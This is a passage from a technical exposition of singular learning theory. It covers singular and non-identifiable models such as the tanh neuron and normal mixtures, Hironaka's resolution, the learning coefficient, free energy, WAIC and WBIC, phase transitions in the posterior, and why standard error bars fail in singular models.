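An identifiable model with an invertible Fisher matrix can still be singular if the true distribution lies outside the model. Suppose a model describes points scattered around a position on a circle of radius 1, with variance 1 in each direction. Its only parameter is the angle of that position. The angle is identifiable, and its Fisher information is 1 everywhere. But if the points are actually scattered around the centre of the circle, every angle fits equally badly, so K and its Hessian are zero at every angle.

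### The crossing in the tanh model

Take the model y = a·tanh(bx) + noise again, with a true function of zero and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then

K(a, b) = ½a² · E[tanh²(bx)] = ½a² · (1 − tanh(b)/b)

which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. At the point (0, 2), the Fisher matrix has an entry of about 0.52 for a and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 1. At (3, 0) it has an entry of 3 for b and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is again 1. At the origin every entry is zero and the rank is 0.

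Away from the origin, each line is the bottom of a trough. Near (0, 2), K is about 0.26a², which rises on both sides of the line and stays flat along it, so a quadratic approximation with one flat direction describes it well enough. The troughs meet at the origin. K is about a²b²/6 near that point, and its second derivatives all vanish at it, so the quadratic approximation there is zero everywhere. But K is about 0.0095 at (0.5, 0.5), so with 10,000 observations the log-likelihood of the zero function would be higher than that of the function at (0.5, 0.5) by about 95 on average.

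If a function is never negative and its zeros form two crossing curves, no smooth change of coordinates can make it quadratic near the crossing. A quadratic function of two parameters that is never negative can be zero only at a single point, along a line or on the whole plane. A smooth change of coordinates can bend the line into a curve but cannot turn it into a crossing. The usual normal approximation to the posterior relies on a quadratic, so it fails at the crossing too.

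The crossing can affect training even when the true parameters lie elsewhere. Neither weight has any effect while the other is zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero at the origin whatever the true function is. Near the origin, the gradient is roughly proportional to the weights, so training that starts at (0.01, 0.01) moves slowly at first. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, link such regions to plateaus, which are long stretches of training with almost no progress.

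### Merging equivalent parameters

We merge equivalent parameters by treating each fibre as a single point of a new space, called the quotient. The map from the quotient to distributions is one-to-one by construction. For the regression with the duplicated column, the quotient is the number line of possible values of β₁ + β₂.

In the tanh model, (a, b) and (−a, −b) merge, so we only need to keep positive values of b. Every point on both axes gives the zero function, so the axes merge into a single point. This leaves two sheets, one with a > 0 and one with a < 0, that touch only at that point. Amari and colleagues describe the same shape for a neuron with several inputs.

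Watanabe rejects merging equivalent parameters as a repair. He writes that if w₀ is a singularity of the original parameter space, its neighbourhood in the quotient space has infinite dimension in general, so merging does not make the parameter easier to understand.

He gives no example, but the tanh model is one. At an ordinary function such as 0.5·tanh(2x), a small change in a moves the function in the direction tanh(2x), and a small change in b moves it in the direction x·(1 − tanh²(2x)). To first order, every other small change is a combination of these two, so the model is approximately a flat plane near this function.

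Near the zero function, the model contains ε·tanh(bx) for small ε and every b, and each b gives a different direction. For example, tanh(3x) is not a combination of tanh(x) and tanh(2x). Since tanh(bx) = bx − b³x³/3 + 2b⁵x⁵/15 − …, the only combination that matches the terms in x and x³ is −5·tanh(x) + 4·tanh(2x). Its coefficient of 2x⁵/15 is −5 + 4·32 = 123, but the coefficient in tanh(3x) is 3⁵ = 243. Larger finite sets of these functions fail in the same way at some higher power of x, so no finite set of directions spans them all.

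The model doesn't contain combinations of these directions either. It includes 0.01·tanh(x) and 0.01·tanh(2x) but not their sum. The directions out of the zero function form what Amari and colleagues call a tangent cone, rather than a plane.

A mixture of two normal populations with variance 1 has the same problem. If v is the first population's share and μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, the mixture is a single normal distribution around zero in three cases:

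- both means are zero, and v can be anything
- v = 0 and μ₂ = 0, and μ₁ can be anything
- v = 1 and μ₁ = 0, and μ₂ can be anything

Merging equivalent parameters turns these three lines into one point. From that point, we can add a tiny population at any μ₁, and each value of μ₁ changes the distribution in a different direction. Amari and colleagues note that only an infinite-dimensional regular space can contain this model.

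The merged mixture model also has sharp points. Suppose v is ¼ and the means are a distance |u| apart, with the overall mean at zero. As u moves away from zero in either direction, the variance rises by 3u²/16. The third moment, which measures lopsidedness, changes by 3u³/32, increasing for one sign of u and decreasing for the other. As u passes through zero, the path therefore reaches the single normal distribution and leaves it on the same higher-variance side, forming a cusp.

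Watanabe's qualifier "in general" is needed because merging sometimes works even at a crossing. If we remove the tanh, the model is y = abx + noise. With a true function of zero, the optimal set is again the two axes, and the Fisher matrix again has rank 0 at the origin. But the function depends only on c = ab, and the merged model y = cx + noise is regular. If we instead replace tanh with a polynomial of degree r that is zero at zero, the directions produced by different values of b all lie in a space of at most r dimensions. To tell whether merging will work, we therefore need to know which functions lie nearby as well as the shape of the optimal set.

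### Hironaka's theorem

Algebraic geometers call the merging step a blow-down. In the model a tanh(bx), it discards useful information, because the value of b on the line a = 0 determines how the function changes as a moves away from zero. With b fixed at 1, the function becomes a multiple of tanh(x), and with b fixed at 2, it becomes a multiple of tanh(2x). After merging, both paths start from the same point.

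Singular learning theory goes the other way and replaces troublesome points with larger sets, by steps known as blow-ups. It relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. In the form that Watanabe uses, K must be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, and the parameters must lie in a closed, bounded region. There is then a new space, with an analytic map w = g(u) back to the parameters, such that in each patch of coordinates

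K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

where the k's are whole numbers, some of which may be zero. The prior density, multiplied by the factor by which g stretches volume, also becomes a product of powers times a positive function. Away from W₀, each parameter corresponds to exactly one point of the new space.

We hardly need Hironaka's theorem for the one-neuron model. Near the origin, K is a²b² times a positive function, and we can absorb that function into a to get K = u₁²u₂². The two lines where K = 0 still cross, but the theorem allows this because they lie along the coordinate axes.

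Watanabe works out a harder case, the two-neuron model a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) with a true function of zero. Near the origin, K behaves like

(ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)²

whose two terms come from the coefficients of x and x³. In one patch, with the variables renamed, his new coordinates are

a = u₁, b = u₂u₄(u₂² − u₃), c = u₁u₃u₄, d = u₂

Substituting these gives ab + cd = u₁u₂³u₄, because the terms with u₃ cancel. The expression ab³ + cd³ contains the same factor. K therefore has the required form, u₁²u₂⁶u₄² times a positive function.

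The accuracy of Bayesian prediction depends on the volume of parameter space where K is below a small threshold t, and on how that volume shrinks as t falls. This volume is hard to calculate directly when the optimal set has a complicated shape, but fairly easy in these coordinates, where K is a product of powers. The rate at which the volume shrinks gives the learning coefficient, which replaces d/2 as the measure of complexity in a singular model.

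The new coordinates also help with the randomness of the data. The log-likelihood of w relative to the best parameter has an average part, which K determines, and a random part. Watanabe divides the random part by the square root of K to put it on a common scale. On the optimal set this ratio is 0/0, and its limit can depend on the path by which w approaches the set. In the two-neuron model, some paths into the origin give functions shaped like x and others give functions shaped like x³. The new coordinates separate these paths. When u₁, u₂ and u₄ are close to zero, the function is approximately a small multiple of x − u₃x³/3, so u₃ determines its shape.

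None of this tells us what the original weights mean. Solving for the new coordinates gives

u₃ = cd³/(ab + cd)
u₄ = (ab + cd)/(ad³)

and each of these mixes all four weights. Neither describes the job of a single neuron. The new space also has more equivalent points than the old one, because u₁ = u₂ = 0 gives a = b = c = d = 0 whatever u₃ and u₄ are. And the coordinates are not unique. Watanabe notes that infinitely many choices satisfy the theorem, although all of them give the same learning coefficient.

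### Describing a model by its observables

In *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models*, Plummer (2026) proposes describing a model by quantities that can be estimated from data, rather than by its parameters. He calls the expected value of a function of the data an observable, and a finite list of observables an observable chart.

For the tanh model with evenly spread inputs, we could choose E[xy] and E[x³y]. Both are zero for the flat function, whichever point on the two axes produces it. For any other function, the ratio E[x³y]/E[xy] falls steadily from 0.6 towards 0.5 as b rises from zero (we keep b positive, as before), so the ratio determines b, and E[xy] then determines a. Plotted against each other, the two observables fill two thin wedges that meet at the origin.

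So two numbers are enough to distinguish all the functions in this model, even near the zero function. The infinite dimension in Watanabe's objection concerns only the directions out of the zero function. The objection still matters because K is not a quadratic function of these two observables, however close we come to the tip of the wedges.

Plummer compares how fast the observables and K change along a path through the parameters. If we set a = b = t in the tanh model, the function is about t²x, so E[xy] is proportional to t² and K to t⁴. He calls these exponents the observable order (2) and the divergence order (4). His main theorem states that the divergence order is at least twice the observable order if the chart is first-order complete, meaning that whenever the observables don't change to first order along a path, the distribution doesn't either.

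That condition is too weak for the theorem as he states it. A counterexample is the normal model with mean θ² and variance 1 at θ = 0, with E[x²] = 1 + θ⁴ as the only observable. Neither the observable nor the distribution changes to first order, so the chart is first-order complete. The observable has order 4, so by the theorem, the divergence should have order at least 8, but it is ½θ⁴, which has order 4. The proof works for observable orders of 1 and 2. For a higher order k, it needs a chart that is complete up to order k − 1, a stronger property that Plummer also defines. Using E[x] as the observable would have avoided the problem, since it equals θ² and has order 2.

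Plummer lists other limits of his framework. It describes a model only near one distribution, doesn't specify which observables to choose, and has no established connection to the learning coefficient. The observables also describe the behaviour of the whole network. In his example of a neuron a·tanh(wx + b) with a close to zero, changes in w and b affect the observables only through their products with a. When a is zero, no chart can recover w or b.

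### How common singular models are

Statisticians first encountered singular models when they tried to count the populations in a mixture. The usual test statistic compares the best likelihood with one population to the best likelihood with two, and in a regular model it converges to a known distribution. Amari and colleagues recount that Hotelling and Weyl noticed strange behaviour in mixtures in 1939, and that Hartigan suggested in 1985 that the statistic keeps growing, roughly like log log n for n observations. Fukumizu found in 2003 that it can grow like log n for neural networks. Amari and colleagues complain that statisticians usually excluded such cases as pathological, although these cases are common throughout layered models.

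Watanabe titled a 2007 paper "Almost all learning machines are singular". The singular models in his 2022 review include neural networks, several kinds of mixture models, matrix factorizations, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and latent Dirichlet allocation (a method for finding topics in documents). Amari and colleagues add some standard time-series models and the problem of finding when a series changes.

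"Almost all" refers to types of model, not parameters. In the tanh model, for example, the Fisher matrix is singular only on the two axes. For deep networks, however, Watanabe reports that the Hessian near a trained parameter generally has a rank far below the number of parameters. Some of that shortfall can be harmless, such as the part caused by the arbitrary scales of ReLU neurons.

### Singular points in the space of functions

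Geometers use "singular" in yet another sense. They call a function singular if the set of all functions that a network can compute is not smooth at that function. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) describes this notion and the one in singular learning theory as "different and incomparable".

Suppose a model predicts the point (sin θ, sin 2θ) for 0 ≤ θ < 2π. The Fisher information is positive everywhere, but the predictions trace a figure eight that crosses itself at (0, 0), which both θ = 0 and θ = π produce. By contrast, the model with mean θ³ has zero Fisher information at θ = 0, but its set of possible means is the number line, which is smooth.

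Shahverdi and colleagues study networks with a generic polynomial activation function of high degree. For fully connected networks with more than one neuron in every layer before the output, they prove that almost every function comes from only finitely many parameter settings. They also prove that, under some conditions on the widths and the polynomial, the functions of subnetworks, in which some hidden neurons have no outgoing connections, are singular points of the set of functions the architecture can represent. The argument is a finite version of the one about ε·tanh(bx). A disconnected neuron can have any incoming weights, and for each choice the function changes in a different direction when the neuron is reconnected. These directions span more dimensions than the set of functions has.

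Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input, behave differently. In the single-channel networks that Shahverdi and colleagues analyse, the derivative of the parameter map has full rank except where the parameters give the zero function. Singular points remain, and all of them come from subnetworks, but they are self-crossings like the one in the figure eight.

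The difference matters for training. In a fully connected network with an activation that is zero at zero, the gradient is zero for a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, as with the tanh neuron at the origin. If the other weights are at a stationary point of the smaller network, the whole network is also at a stationary point. Shahverdi and colleagues show that subnetworks give such stationary points for a non-negligible share of datasets, and suggest this as one reason fully connected networks tend to discard neurons. They leave open whether these points are minima or saddles. In the convolutional networks, they show that subnetworks give stationary points for only a negligible share of datasets, except at the zero function.

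They also left open whether subnetworks account for all the singular points of fully connected networks. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that they do not. His smallest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, two outputs, no biases, and squaring as its activation function. It computes

(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)²

One set of weights squares x and y separately in the first layer. The second layer forms the sum and difference of x² and y² and squares them, which gives the outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². Another set starts by squaring x + y and x − y. Half the sum of these squares is x² + y², and half their difference is 2xy. Squaring again gives (x² + y²)² and 4x²y², and subtracting 4x²y² from (x² + y²)² gives (x² − y²)². Both sets therefore give the same outputs, which are 25 and 9 when x = 2 and y = 1.

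Reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one version into the other, and neither has a spare neuron. The set of functions has 8 dimensions (12 weights minus 4 arbitrary scales). Small changes to either version can move the function in 8 independent directions, but the two sets of directions together span at least 9 dimensions, so two smooth sheets of functions cross at this point. The derivative at each version has the highest rank the rescalings allow, so someone who examined only one version would see no sign of the other.

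Graziani proves that, for networks satisfying a mild condition, singular points outside the subnetworks can arise in only three ways. The derivative of the parameter map can lose rank, separate sets of parameters can give the same function, or the weights can grow without bound while the function approaches a limit. An example of the third is the tanh network (tanh((b + t)x) − tanh(bx))/t, which approaches x·(1 − tanh²(bx)) as t goes to 0, while its outgoing weights, 1/t and −1/t, grow without bound.

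All of Graziani's examples involve separate sets of parameters. He confirmed by exact computation that the construction works in 19 architectures with two consecutive squaring layers, some of which also have cubic layers. The construction relies on squaring and fails for cubes and higher powers. He conjectures that networks with sufficiently high powers have no such singular points once redundant linear layers and chains of single neurons are removed.

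## The learning coefficient and what it predicts

A Bayesian who fits a singular model gets a posterior spread over many parameter values, and the predictions average over all of them. The accuracy of those predictions depends on the learning coefficient λ, which one can use without knowing what any single weight does.

### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below a small threshold ε. With a uniform prior, this is the share of the parameter space where the model is nearly optimal. As ε approaches zero,

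V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and its multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks. A larger m slows it a little further.

Two functions on the unit square, where a and b each range from 0 to 1, illustrate the difference between regular and singular cases. The function K = a² + b² is regular. It is below ε inside a quarter disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The function K = a²b² has the same crossing at the origin as the tanh model does when the true function is zero. It is below ε where ab < √ε, a region of area √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.00008 for the regular function and 0.056 for the singular one. Dividing ε by a further 100 divides the regular area by 100 but the singular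 area by only about 7.

The logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin. Away from the origin, the nearly optimal region around the line a = 0 is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = ½ and m = 1. The strips widen toward the origin, which adds the factor −log ε.

Measuring the volume only near a particular best parameter gives the local learning coefficient, a term used in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) and other papers. The global λ is the smallest of the local ones. If several points tie for the smallest, the one with the largest m dominates (*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, 2026). In the tanh model, every point on the axes has λ = ½, but only the origin has m = 2, so it determines the multiplicity.

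### Calculating λ

In the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem provides, K is a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ), and the prior density, adjusted for the change in volume, is a product of powers |uⱼ|^hⱼ times a positive function. Consider one coordinate by itself. The power u^(2k) is below ε when |u| is below ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating |u|^h over that interval gives something proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The smallest exponent dominates because that power of ε shrinks most slowly. So

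λ = the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

over all coordinates with kⱼ > 0 in all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach this minimum. For K = a²b², both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give ½.

In a regular model, K is close to a sum of d squares near the best parameter. The region where K < ε is then roughly a ball of radius √ε, with a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, sets w₁ = u₁ and wⱼ = u₁uⱼ for the other coordinates. This makes K equal to u₁² times a positive function and scales volume by |u₁|^(d−1). With k = 1 and h = d − 1, the formula also gives λ = d/2.

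In one patch, K for the two-neuron model a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) is u₁²u₂⁶u₄² times a positive function. The change of coordinates multiplies volume there by |u₁u₂³u₄|, so the exponents are 1, 2/3 and 1. No other patch gives a smaller exponent, so λ = 2/3. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

The models compared in the previous section have these coefficients:

| Model and truth | d/2 | λ | m |
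|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, truly fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Normal with mean θ³, true mean 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| a·tanh(bx), true function 0.5·tanh(2x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated column, true sum 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a·tanh(bx), true function zero | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

So λ doesn't measure identifiability. The model with mean θ³ is identifiable and has the lowest coefficient in the table. The tanh model is not identifiable, because it has two best parameters, but it has the same coefficient as a regular model. Its two best parameters are isolated points, so having both doubles the nearby volume, which changes only the constant c.

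λ also depends on how the function is parametrized. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers the network y = b·aʳ·xʳ. This network computes the same functions as the regular model y = c·xʳ, which has λ = ½ everywhere. But at the zero function, the network has λ = 1/(2r) for any r ≥ 2, because K is proportional to b²a^(2r) and a small a alone makes the output tiny.

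Graziani also shows that some geometrically singular functions have an ordinary λ. An example is where two smooth sheets cross in the squaring network from the previous section. The set of functions has 8 dimensions, and λ at the crossing is 8/2 = 4, the same as at a typical function. The crossing doesn't change λ because each set of weights lies on only one of the sheets. A drop in the rank of the parameter map's derivative does lower λ.

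The learning coefficient λ also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at some best parameter inside the parameter space, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice intended to be objective, is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is singular. Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2 in singular models, which removes the advantage they get from a λ below d/2.

### Free energy

A model's free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and its prior give to the data. To calculate that probability, one averages the likelihood over the prior. Compared with the best parameter, the likelihood at w is about e^(−nK(w)), which is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The average is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

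F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

where Lₙ(w₀) is the average log loss of a best parameter on the data. Watanabe proved the first version of this result in 1999. For a regular model, the penalty λ log n is (d/2) log n, the one in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models.

With 10,000 observations and a true function of zero, the penalty for the tanh model is ½ log n − log log n, or about 2.4. For a regular model with two parameters, it is log n, or about 9.2. These figures leave out the constants, but for the two functions on the unit square, the average of e^(−nK) can be calculated exactly. Its negative logarithm is about 3.0 for a²b² and 9.5 for a² + b². The singular model would therefore assign the data about 630 times the probability that the regular one does, although both have two parameters and can match the truth.

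This result requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution, the parameters to lie in a closed, bounded region, and the log-likelihood ratio between a best parameter and any other to be analytic in the parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the extension to dependent data as an open problem.

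A further condition, relatively finite variance, limits the noise in the comparison between parameters. Let f(x, w) be log(p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)), whose average is K(w). The average of f² must be at most a constant times K(w). The condition holds whenever the model can match the truth or the truth is regular for the model.

It fails for the circle model from the previous section if the points are actually scattered around the circle's centre. Every angle then has K = 0, but different angles give different distributions, so f² has a positive average. With 10,000 points and a variance of 1 in each direction, the log-likelihood of the best-fitting angle exceeds that of the opposite angle by about 250 on average, by chance. This gap grows in proportion to √n, which the free energy formula does not account for.

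### Prediction error

To predict the next observation, a Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the posterior. Under the same assumptions, the expected log loss of this prediction is

L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms

where L(w₀) is the lowest expected loss that any parameter can achieve. The excess λ/n follows from the free energy. The predicted probability of the next observation is the probability of all n + 1 observations divided by that of the first n. The expected loss on the next observation is therefore the expected increase in free energy, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. For the tanh model with a zero true function and 10,000 observations, the excess is about 0.00005, half of what it would be for a regular model with two parameters.

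Choosing the single parameter with the highest likelihood loses this advantage. If we fix b in the tanh model and fit only a, the average excess loss is 1/(2n), the same as λ/n. If we also fit b, we choose the curve that best matches the noise, and the excess loss grows. Watanabe gives this as a reason to prefer Bayesian prediction in singular models.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which yields one parameter and need not sample from the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls whether λ also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects "a central open question". Large networks are also far from the large-data limit in which the theory holds. Watanabe's 2024 review acknowledges that even a huge dataset is small relative to a deep network.

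### Estimating prediction error with WAIC

λ is usually unknown because it depends on the true distribution. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the prediction error without using λ.

The loss on the training data is too optimistic, since the same data determined the posterior. On average it falls below the loss on new data by 2ν/n, where Watanabe calls ν the singular fluctuation. For a regular model that can match the truth, ν is d/2 and the correction is d/n, as in the older Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a singular model ν can take other values, but the posterior itself supplies an estimate:

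1. Draw many parameters from the posterior.
2. For each observation, average the probabilities that the draws give it, and take minus the logarithm.
3. For each observation, calculate the variance of its log-probability across the draws.
4. Add the two numbers for each observation, and average the sums over the data.

Suppose there are only two draws, and they assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 to an observation. The average probability is 0.3, which gives a loss of 1.20. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −1.61 and −0.92, with a variance of 0.12. Adding this variance to the loss gives the observation's contribution, 1.32.

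Each step uses only the probabilities p(x|w), so replacing a draw with any other member of its fibre has no effect. A sampler that visits only the half of the tanh model's parameter space where b is positive still gives the right WAIC, provided that the prior treats the two halves alike. WAIC therefore doesn't require the weights to mean anything, but we also can't use it to determine which of several equivalent parameters describes the network's workings.

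*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) compares WAIC with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. The difference between the two shrinks faster than 1/n, even in singular models. The generalization error is the excess of the true expected loss over L(w₀), and the WAIC error is the excess of WAIC over Lₙ(w₀). These errors add up to about 2λ/n, so a dataset that makes the WAIC error unusually low makes the generalization error unusually high, a weakness that cross-validation shares. For example, with λ = ½ and n = 10,000, a WAIC error of 0.00002 goes with a generalization error of about 0.00008.

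Leave-one-out cross-validation requires independent inputs, while WAIC also works in a regression where the experimenter chose the inputs in advance. A common shortcut for cross-validation becomes unstable when one observation has a large influence on the fit, and WAIC relies on a large sample.

### Estimating free energy with WBIC

WAIC measures how well a model predicts. To compare models by how probable they make the data as a whole, we need the free energy, which is defined by an integral that takes a lot of computation. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces the integral with a single average over a modified posterior.

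Multiplying the prior by the likelihood raised to a power β between 0 and 1, then normalizing, gives a modified posterior. This is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of the product before normalizing, so that F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the free energy. The slope of F(β) is the average total loss, nLₙ(w), under the modified posterior. Since F goes from zero to the free energy over an interval of length one, its slope must equal the free energy at some β in between.

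Watanabe proves that this β is close to 1/log n, which is about 0.11 for 10,000 observations. At a small β, the average total loss exceeds nLₙ(w₀) by about λ/β, so at β = 1/log n the excess is about λ log n. To compute WBIC, one samples from the posterior at this β and averages the total loss over the draws. As with WAIC, the calculation uses only the probabilities that each draw gives to the data. The difference between the averages at two values of β also gives an estimate of λ. For a regular model, WBIC approaches the ordinary BIC.

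*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the expected value of WBIC lacks the (m − 1) log log n term of the quantity it approximates. For K = a²b² on the unit square, without the random part, WBIC gives a penalty of 3.6 at n = 10,000, where the exact value is 3.0, and 8.2 at n = 100 million, where the exact value is 7.0. WBIC can also have a random error that grows like the square root of log n, although this error vanishes in regular models and some singular ones.

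WAIC and WBIC can select different models without either being wrong, because they estimate different quantities. WBIC estimates the free energy, which is the total loss from predicting each observation using the ones before it, including the first few, when the model had little data. WAIC estimates only the expected loss on the next observation.

### Jumps as the data grow

The same formulas apply to separate regions of one model's parameter space. If region k has lowest expected loss Lₖ and learning coefficient λₖ, its free energy is about nLₖ + λₖ log n. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Because the fit term grows like n and the penalty only like log n, a region that fits worse but has a smaller coefficient can hold most of the probability when n is small and lose it to a better-fitting region as n grows.

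Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, and region B has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 10.

| Observations | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 |
| 3,000 | 316.0 | 350.1 |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 |

The switch happens near n = 7,100. By 10,000 observations, the odds are more than 10¹¹ to 1 in favour of B. Watanabe calls this a phase transition, after abrupt physical changes such as water freezing. A and B may be far apart in parameter space, so the typical weights can change completely even though each new observation carries little information. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior narrows around one value as data accumulate. Watanabe worries that such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

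The switching point in the table is approximate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the log-odds between two regions in terms of their losses on the observed data, and those losses vary between datasets. If B matches the truth and A comes close to it, the difference in log-likelihood near the switch has a standard deviation of about 12, which is enough to move the switch by about 1,300 observations in either direction. Differences in the regions' volumes, which the formula leaves out, also move it.

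The dominant region also may not predict best. Predictions that use only the parameters in region k have an expected loss of about Lₖ + λₖ/n. By this measure, B predicts better than A beyond 800 observations. At 3,000 observations, the expected loss is 0.101 in A and 0.093 in B. Almost all of the posterior is still in A, however, because the free energy includes B's larger losses on the early observations.

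*Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes the same competition in program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given data. A slightly wrong program with a small learning coefficient can dominate the posterior at small and moderate sample sizes, although a correct program dominates once the sample is large enough. The parameters that the posterior favours at a given sample size may therefore implement a simpler rule than the ones it would favour with more data.

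Changing the prior can also cause a jump. Suppose we fit the mixture of two normal populations from the previous section to data from a single normal distribution with mean zero, and the prior density of the first population's share v is proportional to v^(α−1)·(1 − v)^(α−1). The coefficient is (1 + α)/2 at parameters where one population is empty and ¾ at those where both populations have the same mean. The posterior therefore tends to leave one population empty if α is below ½, and to make the two populations identical if α is above ½. The fitted distribution is nearly the same in both cases, but a researcher who interpreted the parameters literally would report one population in the first case and two in the second, because of the value of α chosen before seeing any data.

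### Recent exact values and finite-sample bounds

Mathematicians have worked out λ for many individual types of model. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025), for example, derives it for factor analysis, a standard method for explaining correlations through hidden variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm that calculates the local λ exactly for any model with two parameters, provided that K has an equivalent polynomial near the point of interest. They apply it to polynomial networks that reuse the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. With squaring as the activation function and a true function of zero, λ falls from 3/4 with one layer to 1/4 with two, 3/28 with three, 1/20 with four and 3/124 with five. At 10,000 observations, the penalty λ log n drops from 6.9 to 0.2, while the number of parameters stays at two. λ probably falls because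 repeated multiplication by small weights makes the output vanish faster near the origin.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, replace the large-sample limit with a bound that holds at any sample size. Their condition on the noise covers, for example, squared error with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss, averaged over the posterior, is then at most a constant times

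(λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C)/n

where C does not depend on n. The leading term is larger than λ/n by a factor of log n, and the bound applies to the average loss of parameters drawn from the posterior rather than to the loss of their averaged prediction.

One of their applications is filling in the missing entries of a matrix, such as users' ratings of films. The model writes the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. With 1,000 rows, 20 columns and an inner dimension of 10, it has 10,200 parameters. Half of that is 5,100, but λ is only 1,090 if the true matrix has rank 2. However, the constant C includes a term that grows like the square of the inner dimension times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, multiplied by a logarithm. Without the logarithm, that product is 102,000 here, while λ log n is only about 15,000 even at a million observations. The smaller λ may therefore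 do little to tighten the bound at realistic sample sizes.

For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on λ from Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023). If the fitted network is large enough to contain a smaller one that computes the true function, λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in the smallest such network. For example, if the smallest network has one input, three hidden neurons and one output, it has 10 parameters, so λ is at most 5 even if the fitted network has a million. ReLU networks are not analytic, but the bound still holds because an upper bound only requires showing that the volume of nearly optimal parameters is large enough.

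## Uncertainty about non-identifiable parameters

The learning coefficient measures how accurately a singular model predicts, but it doesn't give a range of plausible values for any one parameter, which is usually reported as an error bar. Error bars narrow steadily as data accumulate in a regular model, but in a singular model they can stay wide however much data there is, or be narrow because of the method used to compute them.

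### Error bars in a regular model

Suppose the model is y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, the true function is 0.5·tanh(2x), and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we require a > 0, only the parameter (a, b) = (0.5, 2) fits. Near it, the log-likelihood is shaped like an upside-down bowl, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution. Its covariance matrix is the inverse of n times the Fisher information matrix, and the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. With 10,000 observations, these are 0.030 for a and 0.27 for b. Both shrink like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many observations makes them ten times smaller.

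Maximum likelihood gives the same numbers. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, which Amari and colleagues take as the benchmark for regular models, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. As n grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches this limit and its errors become normally distributed. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate then covers the true value in about 95% of datasets, and the prior hardly affects the answer.

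### Standard errors and the Laplace approximation

Suppose the true function is zero. The Fisher matrix then has no inverse at any of the best parameters, so the formula for the standard errors cannot be applied. Software still reports standard errors because it evaluates the matrix at the fitted parameter, where noise has moved a slightly away from zero. With 10,000 observations, a fit of (a, b) = (0.01, 2) gives b a standard error of about 13, and a fit of (0.02, 2) gives about 6.7. Neither number measures the distance from a true value of b, because every value of b is correct when a = 0.

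The maximum-likelihood estimate isn't asymptotically normal either. For any fixed b, the estimate of a is close to zero, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. When b is fitted too, its estimate is the value for which tanh(bx) best matches the noise. The true function is zero, so no value of b is more correct than another, and the estimate of b varies as much between large datasets as between small ones. The fitted function still converges to zero.

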